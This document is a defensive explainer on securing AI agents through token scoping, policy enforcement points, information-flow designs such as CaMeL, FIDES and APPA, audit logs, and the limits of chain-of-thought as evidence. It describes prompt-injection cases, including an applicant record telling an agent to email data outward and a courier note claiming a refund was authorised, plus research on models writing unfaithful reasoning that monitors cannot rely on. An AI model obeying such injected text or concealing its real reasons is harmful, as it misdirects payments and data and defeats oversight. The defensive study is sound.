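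The Model Context Protocol applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that this connection can involve a user, a host application and several clients and servers, sometimes in different organisations. The November 2025 version of *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires a tool server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass them on to other services. Without these rules, a careless or malicious email tool could use the agent's token at the payments service.

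The June draft of the Model Context Protocol left authorization optional. Tools reached over the web should follow its OAuth rules, while a tool that runs on the same computer and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from the local environment. A tool's support for the protocol therefore doesn't show that it checks tokens. The protocol's maintainers replaced that version on 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026) reports that the new version rewrites how authorization works, and quotes the maintainers calling it "the largest revision of the protocol since launch". Descope (2025), in an updated guide, also calls it the most significant of several changes to the authorization rules. SpruceID, which commented in April, before the revision, found permissions in the protocol "frequently under-specified" and objected to asking a person to approve a new OAuth connection for every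 agent interaction.

Standards groups are working on several more proposals. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three of them after a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Two are independent but are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The third, AIMS, belongs to the WIMSE group. A company building an agent today can use finished standards to issue short-lived, detailed tokens that name both parties and work only for their holder, but the standards for carrying that authority through long chains of agents and services are likely to change.

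### Familiar mistakes

The NIST post argues that established standards already cover many of the basics, and that early agent projects are neglecting them to get features out quickly. Drawing on the responses to the concept paper, it describes five bad practices:

- Credential sharing: people give agents their own passwords, so nobody can establish whether a person or an agent carried out a transaction.
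- Long-lived credentials: developers give agents keys that work for anyone who has them, and often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs.
- Broad access: companies grant agents wide, role-based permissions, although an agent may try many routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.
- Local user accounts: an agent runs on someone's computer with that person's permissions, which combines impersonation with broad access.
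- Over-reliance on human approval: people who receive too many requests approve them without reading.

Each of these problems can make the others worse. An agent that runs under a developer's account can read the developer's files, and one of those files may contain a long-lived key to the payments service. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an abandoned credential. A one-minute token for a $30 refund therefore restricts the agent only if it cannot reach a broader key. For local agents, NIST suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit what they can access.

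Companies can fix most of this for agents they run themselves, but agents that belong to customers are harder. If a customer gives a personal shopping agent their password, the shop receives an ordinary login and may have no way to tell that software is using it. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of their project.

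### Reach and use

A reader commenting under the NIST post states the main objection to all this: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The reader argues that companies can't simply extend existing identity systems to agents, because agents are probabilistic. Another reader notes that an agent can change tools, data sources or methods during a run, so the run as a whole may no longer match what the user authorised, even if every identity and permission is valid.

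The objection is correct that a token for up to $30 on order 4417 allows the agent to refund a kettle that arrived intact. It also allows a refund on day 41, unless the shop makes the thirty-day rule a condition for issuing the token. The shop can set such conditions on anything in its records, such as the order's date, price and owner, but not on questions that need judgment, such as whether a broken promise justifies a late refund.

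Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent that may read a customer's orders and send email could send the order history to a stranger. Similarly, Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of information that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user has the right to see the result.

Limiting an agent's reach can greatly reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. Suppose the shop has 20,000 refundable orders averaging $60. A bad run with an unrestricted service account could pay out $1.2 million. If the agent can act only for customer 882 and refund at most $50 per order, the most it can pay out is $75. A token for the task lowers that to $30. SpruceID makes this argument about prompt injection, saying that the agent's capabilities still limit what it can do even if an injection succeeds. These limits hold regardless of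 how well the model resists injections, as long as the payments service enforces the tokens. However, they apply to a single run, so someone with a hundred stolen customer accounts could repeat the attack on each.

A separate identity also lets the shop stop one agent quickly. If engineers disable the refund agent at noon, it can't obtain new tokens, and its last one-minute token expires by 12:01. A permanent key in a configuration file would keep working until someone cancelled it.

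## What can be enforced on each action from outside the model?

A policy enforcement point is code outside the model that allows, refuses or changes each tool call before it takes effect. An access token fixes in advance what an agent can reach, whereas a policy enforcement point can use facts that didn't exist when the run began, such as how much the agent has already refunded that afternoon.

### One refund, from request to result

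Take the $30 refund call for order 4417. Ordinary code first checks its form: the order number has four digits, the amount is a positive sum in whole cents, and there are no unexpected fields. The enforcement point then collects the facts it needs. It reads the identities of the agent and the customer from the token, and it looks up the order itself, because the agent's history could contain a false delivery date. With those facts it applies the shop's policy, which might look like this:

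```
decide(caller, call):
    order = orders.look_up(call.order_number)
    if caller.agent != "refund-agent":                      refuse
    if order.customer != caller.customer:                   refuse
    if call.amount > order.amount_paid - order.refunded:    refuse
    if order.days_since_delivery > 30:                      ask staff
    if call.amount > 100:                                   ask staff
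    otherwise:                                              allow
```

The kettles arrived 41 days ago, so the fourth rule sends the call to a member of staff. If they approve it, the enforcement point runs that exact call, with the same order number and amount.

The result comes back through the enforcement point too. The payments service might return the last digits of the customer's card, a fraud score and a free-text note from the bank. The agent needs only "refunded, $30.00", so the enforcement point removes the rest. The agent then can't leak the fraud score in an email, and any text injected into the bank's note doesn't reach the agent's history.

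All of this works no matter how persuasive the customer's message was, as long as the agent has no other route to the payments service. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses an operating-system kernel to close the other routes. In its example, a policy file lists the tools for each agent in a team that pays a company's bills, and the system gives each agent a channel only to its listed tools. The team's coordinator can check the bank's status and add a payee, but it has no channel to the function that executes a payment.

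The coordinator is linked to a payment agent, however, and could ask it to pay a bill. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) handles such requests by allowing only the tools that every agent in the chain may use. This prevents an agent from gaining permissions by asking another agent to act for it, but it would also prevent this coordinator from getting a bill paid unless the company gave it payment rights. Companies that split work among agents therefore have to decide when an agent may request an action that it isn't permitted to take itself.

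### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The refund policy has a gap. A business customer with fifty recent orders could talk the agent into fifty refunds of $99, a total of $4,950, and no single call would exceed the $100 limit. To close it, the enforcement point has to keep a running total:

```
before each refund, in one indivisible step:
    if total_today[customer] + call.amount > 200:    ask staff
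    otherwise:    total_today[customer] += call.amount

if the payments service confirms that it paid nothing:
    total_today[customer] -= call.amount
```

Two refunds of $99 now go through and the third goes to staff, so the customer can get at most $200 a day without review. The shop also needs a limit on the agent's total refunds across all customers, to limit losses from stolen accounts.

The step has to be indivisible because several copies of the agent may run at once. If $100 remains and two copies check the total at the same moment, each could find room for a $99 refund and pay it. The shop also may not know whether to count a refund if the payments service pays but the connection fails before it confirms. The code above counts the refund until the service confirms that it paid nothing, which is safer for a spending limit than leaving it out. A common precaution is to give each intended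 payment a unique number, called an idempotency key, so that the service ignores a repeated request.

A rule can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. The shop might require a staff inspection before any refund over $100, or forbid a second replacement for the same kettle. It might also stop the agent from emailing a new address once it has read a customer's order history. Permissions can also change during a run. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, tracks quotas and single-use approvals across calls, including failed calls, while the task's permissions change.

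Refusing calls can't enforce every rule. If the shop wants an email after every refund, the violation is a call that never happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, handle such rules by checking a complete plan before it runs. Their software converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them. In the notation they use, the shop's rule would be

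AG(refund → AF email)

AG means "in every state on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the search finds a path with a refund and no email, it returns that path to the model as feedback, and the model repairs the plan.

Checking in advance can also save work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. With a check on each call, an agent might analyse an alert at length before its attempt to disconnect the computer is blocked. The advance check rejects the plan before the first tool call. It treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also needs a plan, which the shop's open loop doesn't have. For that kind of agent, code can test the rule when the model tries to end the run, and keep the run going until the email has been sent.

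### Labels on data

A policy on amounts and order numbers doesn't cover where the values came from. When the agent sends an email, the address may come from the customer's account or from text a stranger wrote in a delivery note, and the two calls look alike. Information-flow control tracks the source by attaching a label to each piece of data. Software passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and the enforcement point checks the labels before a call.

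Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. Combining two pieces of data gives

(t₁, R₁) + (t₂, R₂) = (the less trusted of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where t is the level of trust and R is the set of permitted readers. Suppose that customer 882 and the staff may read an order, while the courier and the staff may read the delivery note. A summary of both is untrusted if the note is, and only the staff may read it.

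Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. This second policy limits what a prompt injection can leak, but doesn't stop the injection by itself.

These policies block a lot of legitimate work in a plain agent loop. The model receives the whole history before each output, so each output takes on the strictest label in the history. The shop's agent begins by reading a customer's message, which is untrusted, and from then on it may not issue a refund to anyone. Reading more data can't help, because combining data never loosens a label. CaMeL, FIDES and APPA are three ways around this problem.

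### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's 2025 system CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the data that the program will handle. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

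Suppose a member of the shop's staff types: "If the courier's note for order 4417 reports damage, refund one kettle and email the customer." The privileged model might write:

```
order = orders.look_up("4417")
damaged = quarantined_model("Does this note report damage?",
                            order.delivery_note, answer = yes_or_no)
if damaged:
    payments.refund("4417", order.unit_price)
    email.send(order.customer_email, "Your refund is on its way.")
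```

If the note contains an instruction to refund order 5120, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote the program never received the note. Untrusted data can't add a path to the program, but it can still affect which existing path runs. The note can cause a wrong answer about the damage, which would lead to a $30 refund for an intact kettle. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

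Fixing the steps doesn't protect the values that pass through them. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel receives the message, although every step runs as planned. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the arguments and their records and returns a decision and a reason.

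CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That suits an assistant that works for the person typing, but the shop can't trust a stranger's request for money in the same way. The shop would have to use its own standing instructions as the request and treat the customer's message as data. The privileged model would then write something close to the compiled refund procedure anew for each message, so the shop might as well write the procedure once and review it.

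Some requests also require what CaMeL prevents. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the test with CaMeL's policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a loop that went through the file and had a branch for every tool. Although the program was fixed in advance, the file's contents could trigger any action in it, and two attacks succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

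A program written in advance also somewhat lowers success on ordinary tasks, because the model can't look at one result before deciding on the next step. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and similar fixed defences lose up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a lead agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its policies were off in these tests, so the loss comes entirely from separating the plan from the data.

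Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The lead agent correctly treated the record as untrusted data, but then pasted the summary into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated everything from the lead agent as its user's request and wrote a program that sent the email.

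Their remedy is to send instructions and data to the second agent separately, with an interpreter that refuses any instruction containing a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 12.9% is an average across models that differed widely. Without any of these defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to measure how much a fixed defence adds to a current model. The defences' drawbacks can still be measured, so the trade-off looks worse than it would against an attacker who adapts.

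### FIDES

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise it. If the model reads the contents itself, the model's whole history becomes untrusted, and the enforcement point refuses any consequential action after that.

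The design makes an exception for short answers. A policy can let the model act on a yes-or-no answer that a quarantined model has drawn from untrusted text, because one bit of information is too little to hold an instruction. The answer could still be false, as with CaMeL.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

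| Task group | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With a policy enforced, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks and a basic agent completed 42%, a difference the paper reports as 8% more tasks. The ordinary agent without a policy averaged 84%, so the whole defence lowered completion by about 34 percentage points. The loss was smaller with a better model, OpenAI's o1, which raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some failures were correct behaviour, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the defence is meant to prevent.

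Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text cut that to 21, and enforcing the policy as well cut it to zero. The test favored the policy because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. The shop has no list of attacked fields and would have to work out for itself that a courier can write in the delivery note.

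Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to comparing it with an agent that acts freely, because many companies would require a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each design could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own design, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES by telling the model what the policies are, so that the model can take them into account when planning.

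FIDES should be compared with what the shop would otherwise do. The agent gets less useful work done under FIDES than if it could issue refunds freely, but it can do roughly twice as much without staff as it could if they had to check each refund.

### APPA

APPA, or Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), is a design for handling what happens after a system refuses an agent's action. It starts from the fact that labels only get stricter, so an agent that reads one confidential file can lose the ability to do something unrelated. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent checks an employee's personnel record, logs the check, and then sends a routine notice to the whole company. A conventional system blocks the notice because the record is in the agent's history, even though the notice contains nothing from it.

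APPA checks each call twice. Before the call runs, it works out what label the history would have afterwards and checks that label against the policy. This matters when a single call does two things. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it, so checking the label from before the call would allow the leak. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model receives it, in case the tool returned something its description didn't mention.

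When APPA refuses a call, it searches for permitted ways to unblock it and lists them for the agent. There are four kinds:

- The agent can complete a missing earlier step, such as logging a clearance.
- Someone with authority can approve that exact call once, which gives the agent no right to make another.
- Approved code can clean the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can do the reading in a temporary branch, a copy of the run whose history the software later discards.

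Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that uses two of these. The agent has to read a public web page and then update an internal database. It opens a branch to read the page, and the branch may return only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and the name of a component. The branch disappears once it returns these values, along with any injected text. When the agent later proposes a large refund, APPA reports that the refund needs a manager's approval, which covers only that refund. An attacker who controls the page can still choose a false severity, so the company has to decide whether to trust that value.

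The tests used three current models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half of the runs added a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. On AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, agents with APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 720 runs. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks, they completed 87% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Agents without enforcement completed only slightly more of the Bench-Corp tasks, 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. The difference in completion was small mostly because APPA gives agents ways to continue after a refusal. Luna's task success rate fell to 35% without the list of remedies and to 56.5% without branches.

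The comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. But Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features, and they wrote the FIDES policies themselves. They acknowledge that those policies left out several rules the tasks test, such as exact recipients and required earlier steps. On AgentThreatBench, both versions of FIDES completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek, though some attacks on them succeeded. The corresponding author's address is at Archestra, a vendor with a commercial interest in the result. The 1,320 runs without a successful attack also reuse 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than runs of 1,320 different tasks would be.

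### The security box and standard hooks

Commercial systems mostly use simpler checks. AWS calls its version the "security box", a set of fixed controls outside the agent through which every interaction with the outside world must pass. Its argument is that a developer can tell a model to respect a limit, but the model has no reliable way to enforce it, because an injection can override the instruction. AWS's own box includes a gateway that checks individual parameters of a tool call against policies in Cedar, the language that SpruceID also recommends. A Cedar rule for the shop's limit might be:

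```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund_payment", resource)
when { context.amount_in_cents > 10000 };
```

This forbids any caller from refunding more than $100 in one call. Like the shop's first policy, it applies to a single request and uses only the facts supplied with that request. To stop the fifty refunds of $99, other software has to keep the running total and supply it with each request.

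AWS lets teams describe a policy in ordinary language, have a model draft the Cedar version, and then review the draft. The review matters because "No refunds over $100" could mean per call, per order or per customer. Formal analysis of the finished rules can't establish that $100 is the right limit. AWS sells the gateway as part of AgentCore, so it profits if companies follow its advice, but the advice agrees with the research designs. AWS also expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed controls, which would bring back the uncertainty those controls are meant to exclude.

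A company that uses several agent products needs a place in each one to attach its rules. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, defines such places, called hooks. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, a hook fires when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The agent's software then waits for a verdict from a separate program, the Guardian.

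Mandl and colleagues list five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, escalate and defer. For the shop, the Guardian might allow a $30 refund on day 12, deny a refund on a stranger's order, and modify an email by deleting a recipient. It might escalate the refund on day 41 to staff, and defer a payment while the payments service is down. The standard leaves the rules to the company. Mandl and colleagues point out that neither the standard nor APPA specifies where in a process the checks belong.

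Security vendors had a large part in the standard. Its co-creator Michael Bargury is chief technology officer of Zenity, a security vendor, and Pillar Security also contributed. Pillar's *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents* explains that vendors share the interface but each decides how to implement the controls behind it. The shared interface could benefit customers by making it easier to change vendors. But a Guardian can be fixed code or another language model, so a product that follows the standard may give different verdicts on the same action.

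Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project with the same initials. It denies the action if the checking software fails, which is the right default for payments. It also keeps no information between calls, so the shop would again have to supply the running total. Microsoft says that its verdicts are deterministic given the same inputs, and that those inputs can come from classifiers and model-based judges. If one of these changes its answer, the verdict can change too.

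### What fixed rules miss and what they cost

A policy, like a token, can permit a wrong action, such as a refund to a customer who lies about a cracked kettle. Kolluri and colleagues point out that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but doesn't catch a model that misunderstands the request or makes something up. For example, an email that promises a refund the agent never issued breaks no rule on recipients or labels.

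A company also has to write the rules, which can take more work than installing the enforcement point. For information-flow control, it must label what every tool returns and state what every tool may receive. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies partly because choosing them would have meant "making arbitrary choices among many possibilities". APPA lets a company start gradually by treating unlabelled data as unknown. The agent can work with that data until a sensitive action depends on it, and then the call fails unless approved code can supply a label. The shop could therefore begin with refunds and outgoing email, and label other data when a call fails for lack of a label.

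Enforcement lowers the share of tasks an agent completes, but the size of the loss varies widely. It was about 34 percentage points for FIDES with GPT-4o, 13.4 points for CaMeL with the strongest models on AssetOpsBench, and a few points for APPA on its own benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026), whose design limits what agents can delegate, reports a loss of 8.6 points for interactive use on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures can't be used to rank the designs because they come from different tasks, models and policies. They suggest that the loss shrinks as models improve, and that much of it depends on what the agent can do after a refusal.

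*Bounded Agents* also handles the problem of weak attacks sensibly. Its test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded, so the test measures only the enforcement point. The shop can run a similar test by replacing the model with a script.

There is less evidence on delay. A check such as the refund policy needs one database lookup and a few comparisons, which take little time compared with a call to a language model. Designs with a quarantined model add model calls, and Kolluri and colleagues note that fixed defences use more tokens than model-based ones. Defences don't always add steps, though. On the GitLab pages in a set of web-browsing tasks, Prudentia averaged 5.6 to 6.1 turns, depending on the model, and an ordinary agent averaged 5.5 to 6.3. In the study by Dhage that Mandl and colleagues summarise, checking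 a plan before the first tool call affected speed differently for different models.

### Filters that use a model

Another approach is to use a model to detect or prevent attacks. Some filters are small classifiers that flag likely injections in incoming text, as AWS's Bedrock Guardrails does. Others rewrite the text to remove instructions, or remove tools that the task doesn't seem to need. Developers can also train the main model to ignore instructions in data. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, and they need no labels and few rules.

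A model can also judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether the agent's draft email promises a refund nobody issued or insults the customer. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a filter that removed unneeded tools at the start of each task cut successful injections from 152 to 20, about as good a result as FIDES achieved without its policy checks.

The filter is weak because its decision depends on text the attacker writes. The refund policy compares an order's owner with the signed-in customer, and no wording in a message can change the result. A filter has to interpret the message, so an attacker can keep rewording it until one version gets through. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which attacks that adapted to the defence beat a combination of two training-based methods every time and got past 12 other model-based defences with similar ease.

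False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If the shop receives 1,000 messages a month, one of which contains an injection, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages will block about ten of them for each attack it catches. A sensible design uses the filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent, and fixed rules to limit the damage from those that do.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 substantive responses to NIST's request for information on agent security. A fixed enforcement layer was among the most repeated requests. Respondents including Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one such layer outside the model. The reason is the poor record of model-based defences. Two research groups cited adaptive attacks that got past these defences more than 90% of the time.

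Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so they stand to gain from such a requirement, although the evidence for it doesn't depend on them. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST's guidance favours one architecture, the firm whose product already matches it gains a lasting advantage. They expect this even if the standard is voluntary, because courts, insurers and government buyers are likely to adopt it as their measure of reasonable care.

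## What must a log contain to explain an action that nobody programmed?

When the enforcement point lets a refund through and someone disputes it later, the shop has to explain why the agent requested it. For the fixed refund program, engineers already collect most of what they need through distributed tracing. Each incoming request gets an identifier, and every service that handles part of it records a span, a timed entry for one operation. A span also names the operation that started it, so software can join the spans into a tree. A refund for order 3902 might leave this trace:

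```
refund request, release 212              0-412 ms    ok
    orders.look_up     order 3902        8-61 ms     ok
    payments.refund    $25.00           64-371 ms    ok
    email.send         customer 882    374-410 ms    ok
```

The trace contains no reason for the payment, but a reader can find one in the source code. In release 212, the program reaches `payments.refund` only if the order arrived within thirty days and nobody has already refunded it, so both conditions must have held. This method can still fail if somebody has since corrected the delivery date, or if the tracing system kept only a sample of requests, as many do to save storage.

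An agent's trace looks much like a conventional program's, with a model call before each service call. But the source code doesn't explain why the agent made a particular service call, because all of them come from the same line, `result = run(output)`. An ordinary trace doesn't include the text the model received. It may also leave out the model's version and the tool descriptions, which can come from a server that another company updates.

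A programmer adding logging to fixed code can pick the few values that its branches test, but nobody can do that for an agent, because any sentence in its history might have affected the next call. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, similarly says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

### A record for one disputed refund

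An audit record is a protected log from which a reviewer can establish what happened, which program did it, on whose authority and on what information. Suppose the shop's finance team asks in March why the agent refunded $30 on order 4417 in December, 41 days after delivery. The record for that call might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 20931, third model output |
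| User | Customer 882, signed in |
| Agent | `refund-agent`, loop code release 31 |
| Delegation | Token naming the customer and the agent, for up to $30.00 on order 4417 |
| Model | The provider's exact version name, with all settings |
| Prompt | Refund instructions, version 14 |
| Tool descriptions | Set 8, full text |
| Material read | Customer's message (from the customer); order record (from the orders service) with a delivery note (from the courier); shipping record showing no replacement (from the orders service) |
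| Options available | Look up an order, refund a payment, send an email, end the run |
| Call | `refund_payment`, order 4417, $30.00, at 14:02:11 |
| Policy decision | Policy version 6: ask staff, because the order arrived 41 days earlier |
| Approval | Staff member 17 approved this exact call at 14:19:52, after opening the message and the order |
| Result | Payments service confirmed $30.00 at 14:20:07, reference 55102 |

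The finance team can use the log entry to explain fairly completely why the payment went through. Staff member 17 approved it, whatever led the model to propose it. The entry also lists what that person had opened, because an approval based on the customer's own words is more reliable than one based on the agent's summary.

It is harder to establish why the model proposed the refund, and most of the other entries help with that. The record needs the full text of everything the model had read, along with who could have written it. The orders service only delivered the courier's note, so an entry that named just the service would hide the most likely place for an injected sentence. Booth and colleagues include this kind of tracking, for both prompts and data sources, among the areas that NIST's project may explore.

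The list of options available to the agent is easy to leave out of a log. If the agent normally has a tool for passing difficult cases to staff, but that tool was offline on the day, a reviewer who sees only the refund call might blame the instructions.

Customers also dispute refusals, and a refusal leaves no refund call to attach a record to. The shop therefore has to keep records of whole runs, including those in which nothing happened. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, similarly defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't occur, so an email that the agent promised but never sent would count.

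### Replaying a run and reproducing a decision

Durable workflow engines such as Temporal keep a history of every step's result so that a job can continue after a crash. The engine reruns the code from the start but uses the stored result for each step that has already finished. If the history includes the model's outputs, a replay of run 20931 takes the same path every time, without calling the model or paying another $30.

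Replay shows what happened, and engineers can also use it to test the code around the model, for example by passing last month's refund calls through a stricter policy and counting the refusals. They can't follow a run past its first changed result, though, because the model would then have received different text and might have made different calls.

To reproduce the decision, the shop has to send the recorded text to the same model again. The new output may be different, as it may be between any two ordinary runs. An auditor who tries this once therefore can't conclude that the log is false if the model refuses the refund, or confirm anything about the cause if the model produces a refund call.

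Sending the recorded text to the model many times is more informative than sending it once. Suppose the shop sends it 100 times, without executing any of the calls, and 70 of the outputs are refund calls. The estimated refund rate is then 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the December refund was a typical output. If only two of the outputs are refund calls, the December refund was a rare output.

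The shop can also rerun the model with the text changed. Suppose the courier's note included the sentence "Warehouse has authorised a refund", and removing it cuts refund calls from 70 in 100 runs to 5. At most 5 of the 70 refunds would have happened without the sentence, so at least 65, or 93%, depended on it. Sampling error makes the figure approximate, but the drop is good evidence that the sentence caused the original call too.

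Both tests require the full text and the same model, and providers withdraw old models. A company could reproduce the exact output if it ran its own model with repeatable arithmetic, like the version Thinking Machines built, and stored the random numbers used in sampling. It would still have to vary the text to learn what the output depended on.

### What the model's reasoning is worth as evidence

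Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they produce a tool call. For the kettle refund, it might read, "The customer was promised a replacement and none shipped, so a $30 refund is fair." This text may not be the actual reason the model issued the refund.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its output without further checks. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that causally affected the output and correctly describes how they led to it. A common test is to insert an answer into a question as a hint, then see whether the model's choice changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In one such study they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both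 models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

If a model's reasoning mentions an influence only 25% of the time, an omission is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that the courier's sentence influenced the refund, and then finds that the reasoning doesn't mention it. The reasoning would leave the sentence out 75% of the time if it did influence the model, and practically always if it didn't. The chance of influence therefore falls only from 50% to 43% (0.75 / 1.75).

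A model can also invent reasoning to fit an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

The model's own later account is weaker still. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the standard school method. If an auditor asks the shop's agent in March why it paid a refund in December, the model has no memory of the event and will generate new text about the record.

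Written reasoning still has some use despite these results. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well. It also cites a study of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

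Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how the influence of written reasoning on a model's answer varies with difficulty. They took questions that small open models had answered correctly, put an error into one step of the written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step hadn't determined the result. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The errors in school mathematics were changes to numbers and operations, whereas the other two sets shared different kinds of error. When Jia and Mu inserted numerical errors into hard arithmetic as well, the rate was still about 16 times as high as on school mathematics.

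Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring a model by reading its reasoning has a structural problem, because the text carries no signal on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can step in. The timing problem on hard tasks matters less for an audit, since a reviewer reads the text afterwards and can look for the step that went wrong. The missing signal on easy tasks is more worrying for the shop, because a refund decision is probably easy for a current model, and its tidy reasoning may have had little to do with the call. But the models tested have only seven to nine billion parameters, and the test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes what happened inside the model.

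The shop can't use a reliability rate from any of these studies as its own. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. A model can also be hard to monitor even when what it writes appears faithful, because it leaves out important factors.

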